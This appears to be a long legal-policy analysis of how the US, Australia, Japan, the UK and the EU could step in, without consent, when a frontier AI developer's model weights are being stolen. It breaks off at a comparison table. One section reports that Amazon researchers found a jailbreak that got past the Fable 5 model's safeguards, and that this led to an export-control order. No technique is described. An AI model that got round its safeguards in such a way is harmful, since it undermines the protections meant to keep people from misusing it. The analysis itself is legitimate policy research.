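In early 2021, several groups exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs a company's email, and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them control the servers remotely. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds of servers still had them at the end of March. The Washington Times reported that a magistrate in Houston then authorised the FBI to intervene. The FBI copied one group's web shells and sent a command through each one that made the server delete it. According to the Justice Department, the FBI did not repair the flaws in Exchange or look for other malicious software. It emailed the owners whose addresses were public and asked internet providers to notify the rest.

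The second operation targeted the KV botnet, a network of hijacked routers that a Chinese state-backed group called Volt Typhoon used to disguise its attacks. The Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People's Republic of China used to conceal hacking* describes the December 2023 operation on hundreds of home and small-office routers, which federal prosecutors in southern Texas announced. The government obtained a court order that month and confirmed the operation publicly on 31 January 2024, according to The Record's *US confirms takedown of China-run botnet targeting home and office routers*. ASIS International's *FBI* quotes the department as saying that the FBI deleted the malware and blocked the routers' communications with the botnet. Most of the routers were too old to receive security updates from their makers. The FBI did not affect the routers' normal functions or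 collect the contents of their traffic. Restarting a router ended the blocking and left it open to reinfection. Here too the FBI notified owners directly or through their internet providers.

PlugX is malware that another Chinese state-backed group, Mustang Panda, used to steal information from Windows computers. According to Courthouse News, the French security company Sekoia found the server that controlled it in September 2023, and French police had taken over the controls by July 2024. The malware had a built-in command to delete itself, which the FBI tested to make sure it would not affect legitimate functions or collect anyone's files. According to the Justice Department, a federal court in eastern Pennsylvania issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024 and the last expiring on 3 January 2025. The FBI used them to remove PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. It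 notified the owners through their internet providers, and the government delayed public disclosure until January 2025.

These cases show that judges will let the FBI change an innocent owner's computer without consent, but none of the owners is known to have refused. Most PlugX victims did not know they were infected, and contacting thousands of households would have been impractical. The FBI can ask a single AI developer for consent, and if the developer refuses, a judge will want to know why. A large company also has lawyers who can ask a court to suspend a warrant or return what agents took. Nobody contested the three operations, so no appeals court had to decide how far a power to "seize" property lets agents delete or reconfigure what is on a computer.

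The technical task was also much easier than it would be at a developer. The FBI was looking for known malicious code that was identical or nearly identical on every machine, and it could rehearse the removal. An intruder at a developer may be using an engineer's stolen password and the company's own tools, in which case there would be no foreign code to delete. Agents would have to change the company's settings without the engineers who understand them, and a mistake could shut down the service or destroy evidence. The developer's security team might also take the FBI for a second intruder.

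The operations were also slow. The FBI announced the Exchange clean-up six weeks after Microsoft announced the flaws, and the first PlugX warrant came almost a year after Sekoia's discovery. A warrant of this kind would be more useful against a relay server inside the United States. If the thief stored the stolen file there temporarily, agents could copy it as evidence and then delete it from the server as the proceeds of a crime. Servers abroad raise different legal questions.

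### Who can order a private company to defend itself?

If US authorities ordered the developer to act, its engineers would still do the technical work, but the official giving the order would need a statute that authorizes it. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that the President could not do this without authority from Congress.

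CISA can issue binding orders only to federal civilian agencies. On 3 March 2021 it ordered those agencies to patch their Exchange servers or disconnect them. It could only advise private owners to do the same, and hundreds of their servers were still infected weeks later. US authorities have four other powers that can apply to private companies, though these may not cover the companies' network defences.

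#### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can impose this requirement on one company through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

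Model weights fit this system reasonably well. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put certain weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped the rule that May. A letter could still cover a particular company's weights.

But a thief would export the weights without applying for a licence. Commerce could use a letter to stop the developer from sending its weights abroad or showing them to foreign employees, and it could make any licence conditional on better security. These measures might help before a theft, but neither is an order to cut a connection or remove an intruder.

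Commerce might have a better argument under General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to knowingly forward, store or service a controlled item when an export violation is about to occur. If Commerce had already required a licence for the weights and then told the developer that a particular connection was carrying them to China, the developer and its network provider might be breaking the rule by leaving the connection open. This argument seems to be untested, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to punish the victim of a theft for reacting slowly.

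#### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the basis of most American sanctions. The President must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. The President can then block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. President Obama declared such an emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and later presidents extended it, so the declaration requirement need not cause delay.

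The foreign interest is harder to find because the developer's servers and network connection belong to American companies. The government could claim that the thief has an interest in the stolen copy, or in the transfer that delivers it, and forbid Americans to take part in that transfer. But it would stretch the Act to conclude that officials may therefore tell a developer how to configure its own network.

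IEEPA also does not let the President restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 a federal judge blocked the Trump administration's ban on downloads of the video app TikTok partly for this reason. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that an AI model and its outputs arguably also qualify as informational materials. It adds that the Treasury's sanctions office has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

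#### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to secure supplies for the Korean War. It lets the President require companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence and fulfil them before other orders. The President may also allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act defines national defence to include protecting critical infrastructure. Most of its powers expire unless Congress renews them, so officials would need to check that they were in force.

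The government could use the Act to give a developer priority for a security firm's investigators or for replacement servers, but the investigators would still need permission to enter the developer's network. A priority order could not make the developer disconnect its own servers, because it can only require a company to supply something it is able to supply, and disconnection is not something a developer sells. The allocation power is worded more broadly, and an administration might try to stretch it to cover a data centre's link, but it would be asking a court to treat a law about scarce supplies as a power over network security.

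The Defense Production Act's power to gather information comes closer to letting officials act without a developer's agreement. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used this power to make developers of the largest models report their physical and cybersecurity protections for model weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A similar order could help officials identify poorly protected developers, but would not let them require better protection.

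#### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Of the four, only section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 clearly allows the government to close a communications link. If the President proclaims a state or threat of war involving the United States, he may close wire communication facilities or let a government department take control of them. The owner is entitled to just compensation. "Wire communication" includes signals sent by cable, so the section could plausibly cover the fibre that leaves the data centre in California.

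The president can use the section's powers over wire communications only after proclaiming war or a threat of war, although proclaiming a public peril or other national emergency is enough for radio. Proclaiming a threat of war with China to protect one company's files could cause a worse crisis than the theft. The section would let the president close the line, but it gives no clear power to change what happens on the developer's servers, such as by ordering the company to remove the intruder.

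### The Fable 5 order

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against a frontier developer for the first time. It acted because of what people could do with a model, and nobody had stolen the weights.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with the restricted Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it on Thursday, 11 June. An official told Axios that officials talked to Anthropic for hours early on Friday but could not persuade it to withdraw the model (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

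A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller mentioned a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline had passed. This is hard to reconcile with some accounts, such as the law firm HSF Kramer's, which describe the 90 minutes as a deadline in the order.

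The order was an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Its other models stayed online. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

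According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick wrote on 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new screening program that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flagged harmless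 requests more often. Beyond this fix, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

#### Objections to the order

Much of the legal criticism concerned the word "export", because a Fable 5 user never receives the weights. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power. Commerce could reply that access exposes the model to distillation, but Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak because the bureau has said that potential access alone does not count as releasing a technology.

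The letter was also far broader than the regulation it was based on, which deals with military intelligence services in listed countries. The letter applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese officer. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground".

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed Commerce's letter and did not have to. He said Commerce had acted on its own assessment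 of the risk, not on a phone call.

The two sides still disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic says it tested eight other models, some much weaker, and that all eight could produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, thought the government's response was disproportionate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by pausing access or moving to fix the problem. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this technique added little, but the company ran the test itself, and the results do not show what other jailbreaks might have enabled.

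Some critics suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models. Judge Rita Lin struck down that designation in August, writing that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's record in the case "slim". Her ruling shows that a judge will examine a national security claim, but it came six months after the designation.

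No court ruled on the Fable 5 order. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, asked a judge to cancel the order, but it dropped the suit once access returned. A future challenge would be difficult because the 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual court review of agency action. A company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

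#### How fast would it be in a theft?

About nine hours passed between the government's phone call and the end of public access. In that time, a thief could copy the one-terabyte model in the California example about 40 times over the fastest line, or transfer about 40 percent of it at 100 megabits per second. The written order took effect in under five hours, but Anthropic only had to withdraw a service it controlled, whereas a developer told to stop a theft would first have to find the connection carrying the weights.

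An order that copied the Fable 5 letter could even make the model harder to secure, because barring foreign employees from it might remove some of the engineers who know how to protect it. Rozenshtein made this objection in June, and Lutnick's second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5.

The government may not need to send many such letters. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary review of new models. On 26 June OpenAI released its next model to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. After the events of June, a developer may well agree to cut a connection when an official asks, even if the official has no clear power to require it.

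### Going through the cloud or network provider

Officials can ask the owner of the data centre in California to cut the connection, and cloud contracts commonly let the provider suspend a customer whose account threatens security. But the provider would be interrupting one of its biggest customers because of a warning it cannot check, and it might face a claim for lost business if the transfer turned out to be a backup. It would be more willing to block one foreign address than to disconnect the whole service.

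Officials must go to court to compel the provider. A warrant can cover a server in the provider's building regardless of who rents it, although under 2017 Justice Department guidance, prosecutors who want a company's data should approach the company itself where practical. Wiretap and pen register orders can require a provider to help agents monitor traffic, but not to block it.

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their earlier ones. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers suspects dialled. The Court reasoned that the company was closely enough connected to the matter, the burden on it was small, and the FBI could not have done the job without it. A judge who had signed a warrant for the compromised server could use the same reasoning to order the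 provider to disconnect it.

The Act's limits became clear when the FBI wanted Apple's help to unlock iPhones. In February 2016 a magistrate in California ordered Apple to write software that would get the FBI into a dead gunman's phone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way in. Two weeks after the California order, a magistrate in New York rejected a similar request because Congress had considered giving the government such a power but had not done so. Disconnecting a server is much less work than writing new software, but an order under the Act has to support a warrant or another court order, and a judge could not use the Act simply to take charge of a developer's security.

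Sanctions under IEEPA can help if the thief uses an American relay. Once the Treasury has listed a hacking group, American cloud companies may not serve it and must freeze its account. But the Treasury has to know who the customer is, and hackers tend to rent servers under false names.

### What no American law covers

No civilian official has a clear power to order a private AI developer to cut a connection, remove an intruder or let government engineers in when foreign spies are copying its weights. Congress has given officials such powers over other industries. A 2015 law lets the Energy Secretary order electricity companies to take emergency measures, including against a cyberattack, once the President declares a grid security emergency. The Transportation Security Administration can issue urgent security directives to pipeline companies, as it did after a ransomware attack shut down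 the Colonial Pipeline in 2021. Australia's government has a broader power to intervene in many industries.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, as Yona reported in *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*. According to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after catastrophic incidents. This power would not let authorities stop a theft in progress without the developer's agreement, because the theft has not yet caused a catastrophe and shutting down a model leaves its weights on disk, where an intruder can still copy them.

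The law is also unclear about who pays when an intervention goes wrong. Section 706 provides for compensation, but there is no such guarantee when authorities act under a search warrant. In *Lech v. Jackson* (2019), a federal appeals court refused compensation to a family whose house the police had wrecked while trying to arrest an armed shoplifter inside. If the FBI took a developer's service offline by mistake, the developer might have to bear the loss, which gives it another reason to resist.

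## Which other countries allow the state to step in without consent?

Australia's government can defend a company's network without the company's consent, a power no American official clearly has. Part 3A, which Parliament added to the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* in 2021, lets a minister order a company to defend its own network and, if an order would not work, lets government engineers do the job themselves. Japan passed laws in 2025 that aim mainly at the attacker's computers rather than the victim's. British ministers have several older powers and have proposed a new one. The European Union can make demands of an AI developer, but its member countries handle emergencies.

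### When Australia's powers apply

The Minister for Home Affairs must be satisfied of four things before using Part 3A:

1. An incident has happened, is happening or is about to happen.
2. It has affected, or is likely to affect, at least one "critical infrastructure asset".
3. There is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, its defence or its national security.
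4. No existing federal, state or territory regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

If the incident relates to a national emergency that the government has already declared, the minister can skip the third condition.

A silent theft of weights could meet these conditions, because the Act counts a loss of confidentiality as an effect on an asset and defines assets to include computer data. Unlike the reporting laws of California and New York, it does not require damage or injury. The Act also treats access as unauthorised when an employee exceeds their authority, so, unlike the American trespasser exception, it covers a bribed engineer as well as a foreign hacker.

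### Three steps, from questions to intervention

Once the conditions are met, the minister can authorise the head of the Department of Home Affairs (the Secretary) to take up to three kinds of step.

#### Directions to give information

The Secretary can order a company to hand over information that may help the government decide whether to use its powers. The order can be given orally when writing it down would take too long, but a written record must follow within 48 hours. In a case like the California example, an Australian official could telephone the developer and demand to know whether the transfer was legitimate.

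A company cannot refuse to answer on the ground that it might incriminate itself, but in most proceedings courts cannot admit the answer as evidence against it. This gives the company's lawyers one less reason to delay. The Secretary cannot use such a direction to make a company intercept communications.

#### Directions to act

An action direction requires a company to do a specific thing, such as disconnecting a server, or to stop doing something. The minister must approve the exact direction and be satisfied that the company is "unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps" to respond. The direction must also be reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. To judge whether it is proportionate, the minister must consider how it would affect the company's business and the working of the asset.

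The test is whether the company will take all reasonable steps, even if those steps fail. The power might therefore not cover a developer that is doing everything sensible but still failing to stop a foreign intelligence service. In practice, the dispute would probably be about one drastic step, such as taking the whole service offline, that the government considers reasonable and the company does not.

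Breaching a direction is a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison, a fine of 120 penalty units, or both. (Parliament sets the value of a penalty unit and adjusts it for inflation.) Companies can normally be fined up to five times as much as individuals, or roughly A$200,000, which is a small sum for a frontier developer. The protection for companies that obey may matter more. Nobody can sue a company or its contractors for damages over what they did in good faith to comply. A data centre owner told to cut a customer's connection would therefore have less to fear from lawsuits than in the United States.

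#### Intervention by the Australian Signals Directorate

The last step is an intervention request, in which the Secretary asks the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) to act directly on the company's systems. ASD intercepts foreign communications, as the NSA does, and leads the government's technical work on cyber defence.

The minister can authorise this only for a cyber incident, and only if an action direction would not be a practical and effective response. The government does not have to try a direction first. The "unwilling or unable" test applies again, but if several companies are responsible for an asset, the minister has to consider them together. So if the building's owner will cut a connection that the developer refuses to cut, ASD may have no grounds to step in.

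The Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must both agree. They may do so orally if they make a written record within 48 hours. ASD may then:

- access, analyse or change a computer
- copy, restore, alter or delete data and programs
- install software, if it needs this for its analysis
- disconnect a computer from the network, or connect one
- take a computer away

ASD staff can require the company to let them in and help them. If it refuses, they can enter anyway, and police can use reasonable force against property. The Act does not authorise force against people, and staff cannot enter a home.

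The Act does not let ASD use an intervention request to intercept communications. In the example, ASD could find, study and disconnect the compromised server, but it would need another legal power to intercept what the thief was sending. By contrast, FBI agents invited in by a developer can sometimes record an intruder's messages, but they have no clear power to remove him.

#### Limits on all three

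The minister must personally make each decision, and an authorisation lasts at most 20 days. The minister can issue another when it runs out, but must consider how many there have already been. If the government no longer needs an authorisation, the minister must revoke it.

Before authorising an action direction or an intervention, the minister must normally show the company a draft and give it 24 hours to respond. In that time, a thief copying at 100 megabits per second could take the whole model in the example. The minister can skip the consultation if the delay would frustrate the purpose, which it almost certainly would during an active theft.

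The government also may not use either power for "offensive cyber action" against whoever is responsible for the attack. The minister cannot order a developer to hack the thief, and ASD cannot use an intervention request to erase the stolen copy from a relay server that the thief controls. ASD's powers to disrupt criminals abroad come from different legislation.

Unlike American law, the Act settles who pays when an intervention goes wrong, but not in the company's favour. ASD's staff and the police who help them are immune from civil and criminal liability. The Act provides for compensation where the government acquires property, but a developer that lost several days' revenue because ASD disconnected the wrong server might not qualify.

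### Would a developer's data centre be covered?

Part 3A of the Act does not apply to the data centre in the California example, even if many Australians use the model. It could apply if the data centre were in Sydney, but an asset outside Australia is not a critical infrastructure asset, with narrow exceptions for some satellites and undersea cables.

The Act's category for data centres includes a centre only if its owner uses it wholly or mainly to store or process "business critical data" for a government body or for the operator of another critical infrastructure asset, and knows that it is used this way. Such data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run critical infrastructure. A data centre that an AI developer rents to train models and answer questions from the public would not normally qualify.

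The Act is more likely to cover a model that the developer supplies to the Australian military. It covers technology supplied to the military under a contract if the country's defence or national security requires it, and an asset can be a program or a set of data.

The minister can also give directions about a computer that merely belongs to one of the 11 sectors the Act lists. One of these, commercial data storage and processing, would probably include the developer's servers. But the minister can do this only when the same incident also affects, or is likely to affect, a critical infrastructure asset. The theft would meet this requirement if the intruder could move from the developer's servers to a government system in the same building. Because the Act counts indirect effects, the government could also argue that the thief will use the stolen model to attack Australian power stations.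 That argument seems weak, since the later attack would be a separate incident and might never happen.

The safest course for the government would be to settle beforehand whether an AI data centre counts as critical infrastructure. The minister may privately declare an asset critical if it relates to one of the sectors the law covers, is critical to Australia's stability, defence or national security, and public knowledge of its status would put any of these at risk. The owner has 28 days to object, or less if the matter is urgent. Revealing the declaration without authority is a crime, so outsiders would not know whether the minister has already declared an AI data centre critical.

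A second declaration, that the asset is a "system of national significance", allows the Secretary to require the owner to prepare an incident response plan and hold a cybersecurity exercise, which for a developer could include an attempt to steal a dummy weights file. The Secretary can also demand regular technical reports from the system and, if the owner cannot supply them, require it to install software that does. This monitoring needs no consent, although it gathers technical information about the system rather than customers' messages.

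Pressure to widen the Act is growing. Slay (2026), in *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, reported that most respondents thought the Act ill-equipped for new threats and that it does not explicitly address risks from AI. She found broad support for extending it to AI services and the largest cloud companies. Her findings draw on 50 written submissions, 89 survey responses and meetings with more than 600 participants, so they are a good guide to what industry and officials want. But the AI risks she lists are attacks that use AI, reliance on AI services abroad and tampering with training data. She does not list the theft of weights, so an amendment based on her list might not cover a developer's weights.

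The government has since consulted on a second round of reforms, which would "modernise and refine sector and asset coverage", according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to streamline and modernise*. The consultation included public sessions in July 2026 and has closed. Until Parliament changes the Act, a developer's data centre is likely to be covered only if it also serves government or critical infrastructure, or if the minister has declared it.

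### The companies' objections

Cloud companies opposed the intervention power when the government published a draft in 2020. Microsoft argued that a company usually knows best how to respond to an attack on its own systems. It said officials arriving mid-incident would take too long to understand the network and might add to the confusion. Amazon Web Services asked how the government would know that its intervention was helping, and whether a company could appeal.

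The government replied that it would use the powers only as a last resort, when a company would not or could not protect something the country depended on. Parliament's intelligence committee broadly agreed, and in September 2021 it recommended passing the emergency powers quickly and leaving much of the rest of the bill for further consultation. Parliament followed that recommendation in November.

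The final Act partly meets Microsoft's objection by requiring the minister to consider whether a step is technically feasible and how it would affect the asset. But the minister relies on officials' advice to judge this, and those officials may not know the system well. The objection is especially strong for AI developers, whose training clusters are unusual even among large data centres, but weaker when the only step needed is to cut one connection.

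The Australian Government's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021) limits the appeals Amazon had asked about. It exempts decisions under Part 3A from challenge under the main statute on judicial review. Companies can still go to court under the constitution and argue that the minister acted outside the law, but that case is narrower and harder to make. Most of the checks are inside government. Within 48 hours, the minister must send each authorisation to the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, who oversees the intelligence agencies. ASD must report within three months on what it did and whether it worked, and the Secretary must tell the parliamentary intelligence committee about every incident in which the government used a direction or request.

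The law firm Lander & Rogers expected the government to use the powers sparingly, partly because a minister must follow so many steps correctly. That looks right so far, as there appears to be no public record of ASD intervening on a company's network under Part 3A. But the committee's reports need not be public, so ASD could have intervened in secret. Companies that know about the power may also cooperate before anyone invokes it. No court has had to decide what "unwilling or unable" means.

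The argument resumed in 2026 over a different part of the Act. Part 3 lets the minister order a company to deal with a security risk before an incident, but only after an adverse security assessment, an attempt to negotiate in good faith, and normally 28 days' notice. A minister could use it to make a covered developer fix weak protection of its weights. The Department of Home Affairs wants more graduated options so that it can act before threats escalate, for example when hackers have gained access to a network and are keeping it for later use. It proposes requiring the minister to weigh the economic, commercial and social effects first. The Australian Institute of Company Directors accepts ministerial directions as a last resort, including in the immediate response to a serious incident. But it says the government has not clearly made the case for the expansion, and warns that directions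 could conflict with directors' legal duties to their companies.

### Japan: acting on the attacker's server

On 16 May 2025, Japan's parliament passed two laws usually known together as the Active Cyber Defence law. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, they set up cooperation between government and business, permit the use of communications data for cybersecurity, and authorise access to attackers' servers. These powers don't let officials take over the victim's network. If the developer in the example were in Tokyo and refused help, the Japanese government would have to look for the thief's traffic leaving the country or act on the server receiving it.

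#### Collecting traffic data

Japan's constitution guarantees the secrecy of communications, so the law limits what the government may collect and what it may look at. The government can obtain traffic in two ways.

An operator of essential infrastructure, such as an electricity or railway company, can agree to give the government its own communications and can get an analysis of threats in return. A developer could in principle make a similar agreement if it counted as an eligible operator, and the government would then be acting with the developer's consent.

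The government can also have telecommunications companies copy traffic that crosses Japan's borders, including traffic between two foreign countries that only passes through Japan. It does not need the consent of the people communicating, but it must have grounds to suspect that the traffic is connected with a serious cyberattack and must show that other methods would not be enough. An independent commission must approve the collection beforehand.

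Software then picks out technical data, such as IP addresses and times, and discards the rest. *Japan's New Cybersecurity Law Signals More Offensive Posture*, from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, explains that the government will identify threats from this metadata and from traffic patterns rather than from the contents of messages. That might be enough to reveal a theft, as addressing data might be in the United States.

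Japan's cyberdefence law limits the government's analysis to communications with at least one end abroad. A thief who first sent the weights to a rented server in Osaka would therefore escape notice until the file left the country. Reports differ on whether the government may monitor domestic messages. Digital Watch's *Japan approves preemptive cyberdefence law* states that the law explicitly bans this, which is closer to the law than the account in Jiji Press' *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct* (2026), which describes concerns about the monitoring of communications "within Japan" as well as across its borders.

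#### Neutralising a server

If a cyberattack threatens serious harm to life, health or property and action is urgent, specially designated police officers can act on the server behind it. They may tell the server's operator to stop the attack or stop it themselves, for example by deleting malicious programs or changing settings. If the server is abroad, they must first consult the foreign minister.

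The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, have a narrower role. The Prime Minister can order them to join the police when a foreign attacker is mounting an unusually organised and planned attack on important systems and the police need the military's capabilities. These systems belong mainly to government, operators of essential infrastructure and companies that hold certain sensitive information. A frontier developer's systems would not automatically count as important, so the developer might get help from the police but not from the military.

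The same independent commission must normally approve each operation in advance. In an emergency, the police or the military can act first and inform the commission afterwards. The commission has to judge whether an operation was justified without hearing from the owner of the server, who may be the attacker or an innocent company whose machine the attacker has hijacked.

In a weight theft, police could interrupt the transfer by disabling the receiving server, without touching the developer's systems. They could do this even if the developer did not believe a theft was under way. But the thief could switch to another server within minutes and would still be inside the developer's network. It is also unclear whether the law lets police erase the stolen file, because the published examples concern harmful programs, and a weights file does no harm merely by being stored on a relay server.

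#### What is in force

The law takes effect in stages, so sources give different years for its start. In March 2026, Jiji Press reported that the cabinet had chosen 1 October for police and military operations to begin. No operation appears to have become public by early December. The use of communications data was due later. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Japan's New Active Cyber Defense Law* forecast that it would start within two and a half years, which would mean by November 2027. Baker McKenzie's *Japan's Active Cyber Defense Law* (2025) forecast that the whole law would be in effect by 2027.

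Japanese police can already disable an attacking server, but the government does not yet have the full system for finding one. Until then, police will have to rely on tips from victims, foreign governments and security firms, so an allied agency that had seen the weights arrive would be especially useful.

### The United Kingdom

A British developer that wanted help would first call the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, so it has access to secret intelligence about attackers. It advises victims, helps them understand what has happened, and runs a free service that warns companies of suspicious activity on their networks. But it cannot require a company to accept its help or follow its advice.

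#### Warrants for equipment interference

GCHQ can also enter a computer without the owner's consent, under a warrant for what the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 calls equipment interference. The Secretary of State, a senior minister, must consider the warrant proportionate and necessary, for example for national security. A Judicial Commissioner, who is or has been a senior judge, must then approve it. In an urgent case, the minister can issue the warrant first, and the Commissioner decides within three working days whether to approve it. If the Commissioner refuses, GCHQ must stop the interference.

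These warrants exist to obtain information. GCHQ could use one to search a developer's server for traces of the intruder, or to find out where the weights were going. As in the United States, the owner of the computer does not have to be a suspect. The warrant does not in itself give GCHQ a general power to remove the intruder or reconfigure the developer's network.

The Intelligence Services Act 1994 may fill part of the gap, because it lets a minister authorise interference with property without a judge's approval. A minister might use it to let GCHQ disable a server or delete malicious code. Oddly, GCHQ would then need a judge's approval to copy information from a developer's computer but perhaps not to switch the computer off. There is no publicly known case of GCHQ using this power on the network of an unwilling victim. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a judge who oversees both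 kinds of warrant, can inspect what GCHQ has done. A special tribunal hears complaints, though a developer may never find out that GCHQ interfered with its systems.

#### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government has proposed a power more like Australia's action direction. DSIT, the department responsible for technology, set out the plans in its *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Policy Statement* (2025), which it laid before Parliament on 1 April 2025. The government introduced the Bill in November 2025, and the House of Commons debated its principles in January 2026.

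Under the British Bill as introduced, a minister could direct a regulated company to take specific steps if an actual or threatened compromise of its systems endangered national security. The steps would have to be necessary and proportionate. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to £17 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. This would deter a large developer far more than Australia's fine. But the Bill gives officials no power to take over if the company still refuses.

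The Bill would also regulate large data centres, generally those with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if the owner uses the centre only for its own business. Any data centre capable of training a frontier model would be well above either threshold. A minister could therefore order the owner to cut a connection even if the developer renting the centre was not itself regulated. Australia's Act covers a similar data centre only if it serves certain customers.

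Ministers cannot use the new power until Parliament passes the Bill and the government brings that part of it into force, which can happen months later. A developer in Britain should check both dates before relying on the power. Until the power is in force, officials who want a developer to act quickly must persuade it or use the older powers.

### The European Union and its members

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission's AI Office considerable power over the most capable models but no means of stopping an intruder. Providers of these models must adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure that holds it. The AI Office receives incident reports and can require providers to hand over documents and give it access to the model for evaluation.

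If the AI Office finds a problem, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's availability in the EU or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. After a theft, the Commission could use these powers to make a developer tighten its security before another model is stolen, but withdrawing the stolen model from the market would not hinder the thief.

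The European Commission has no emergency team to send in because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state. The AI Act explicitly leaves national security powers unaffected. A state that suspects a foreign intelligence service of copying weights will use its own agencies, classified information and courts, and may be reluctant to share what it knows with 26 other governments.

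The EU coordinates the national systems. Its 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires every member state to have an emergency response team and authorities that supervise important companies, including cloud providers and data centres. These authorities can issue binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy an incident. EU bodies help the national teams exchange information, and countries can ask for help from a reserve of private security firms. Most states missed the October 2024 deadline to put the directive into national law, and national powers still differ.

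Under French law, the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, may place detection equipment on the network of a telecommunications or hosting company when an attack threatens public authorities or certain essential operators. A separate regulator supervises this. If an attack harms the country's security or economic strength, French agencies may also enter the computers it comes from to neutralise its effects. The theft of a leading model from Mistral, the French developer, might well qualify. A developer in another EU member state would depend on that state's laws, even though the same AI Office supervises both companies.

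### The powers compared

None of the powers below requires the developer's consent. They differ mainly in whose computers the state may act on and whether anyone outside the government must agree first.

| Power | Trigger | Who approves | What the state may do | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
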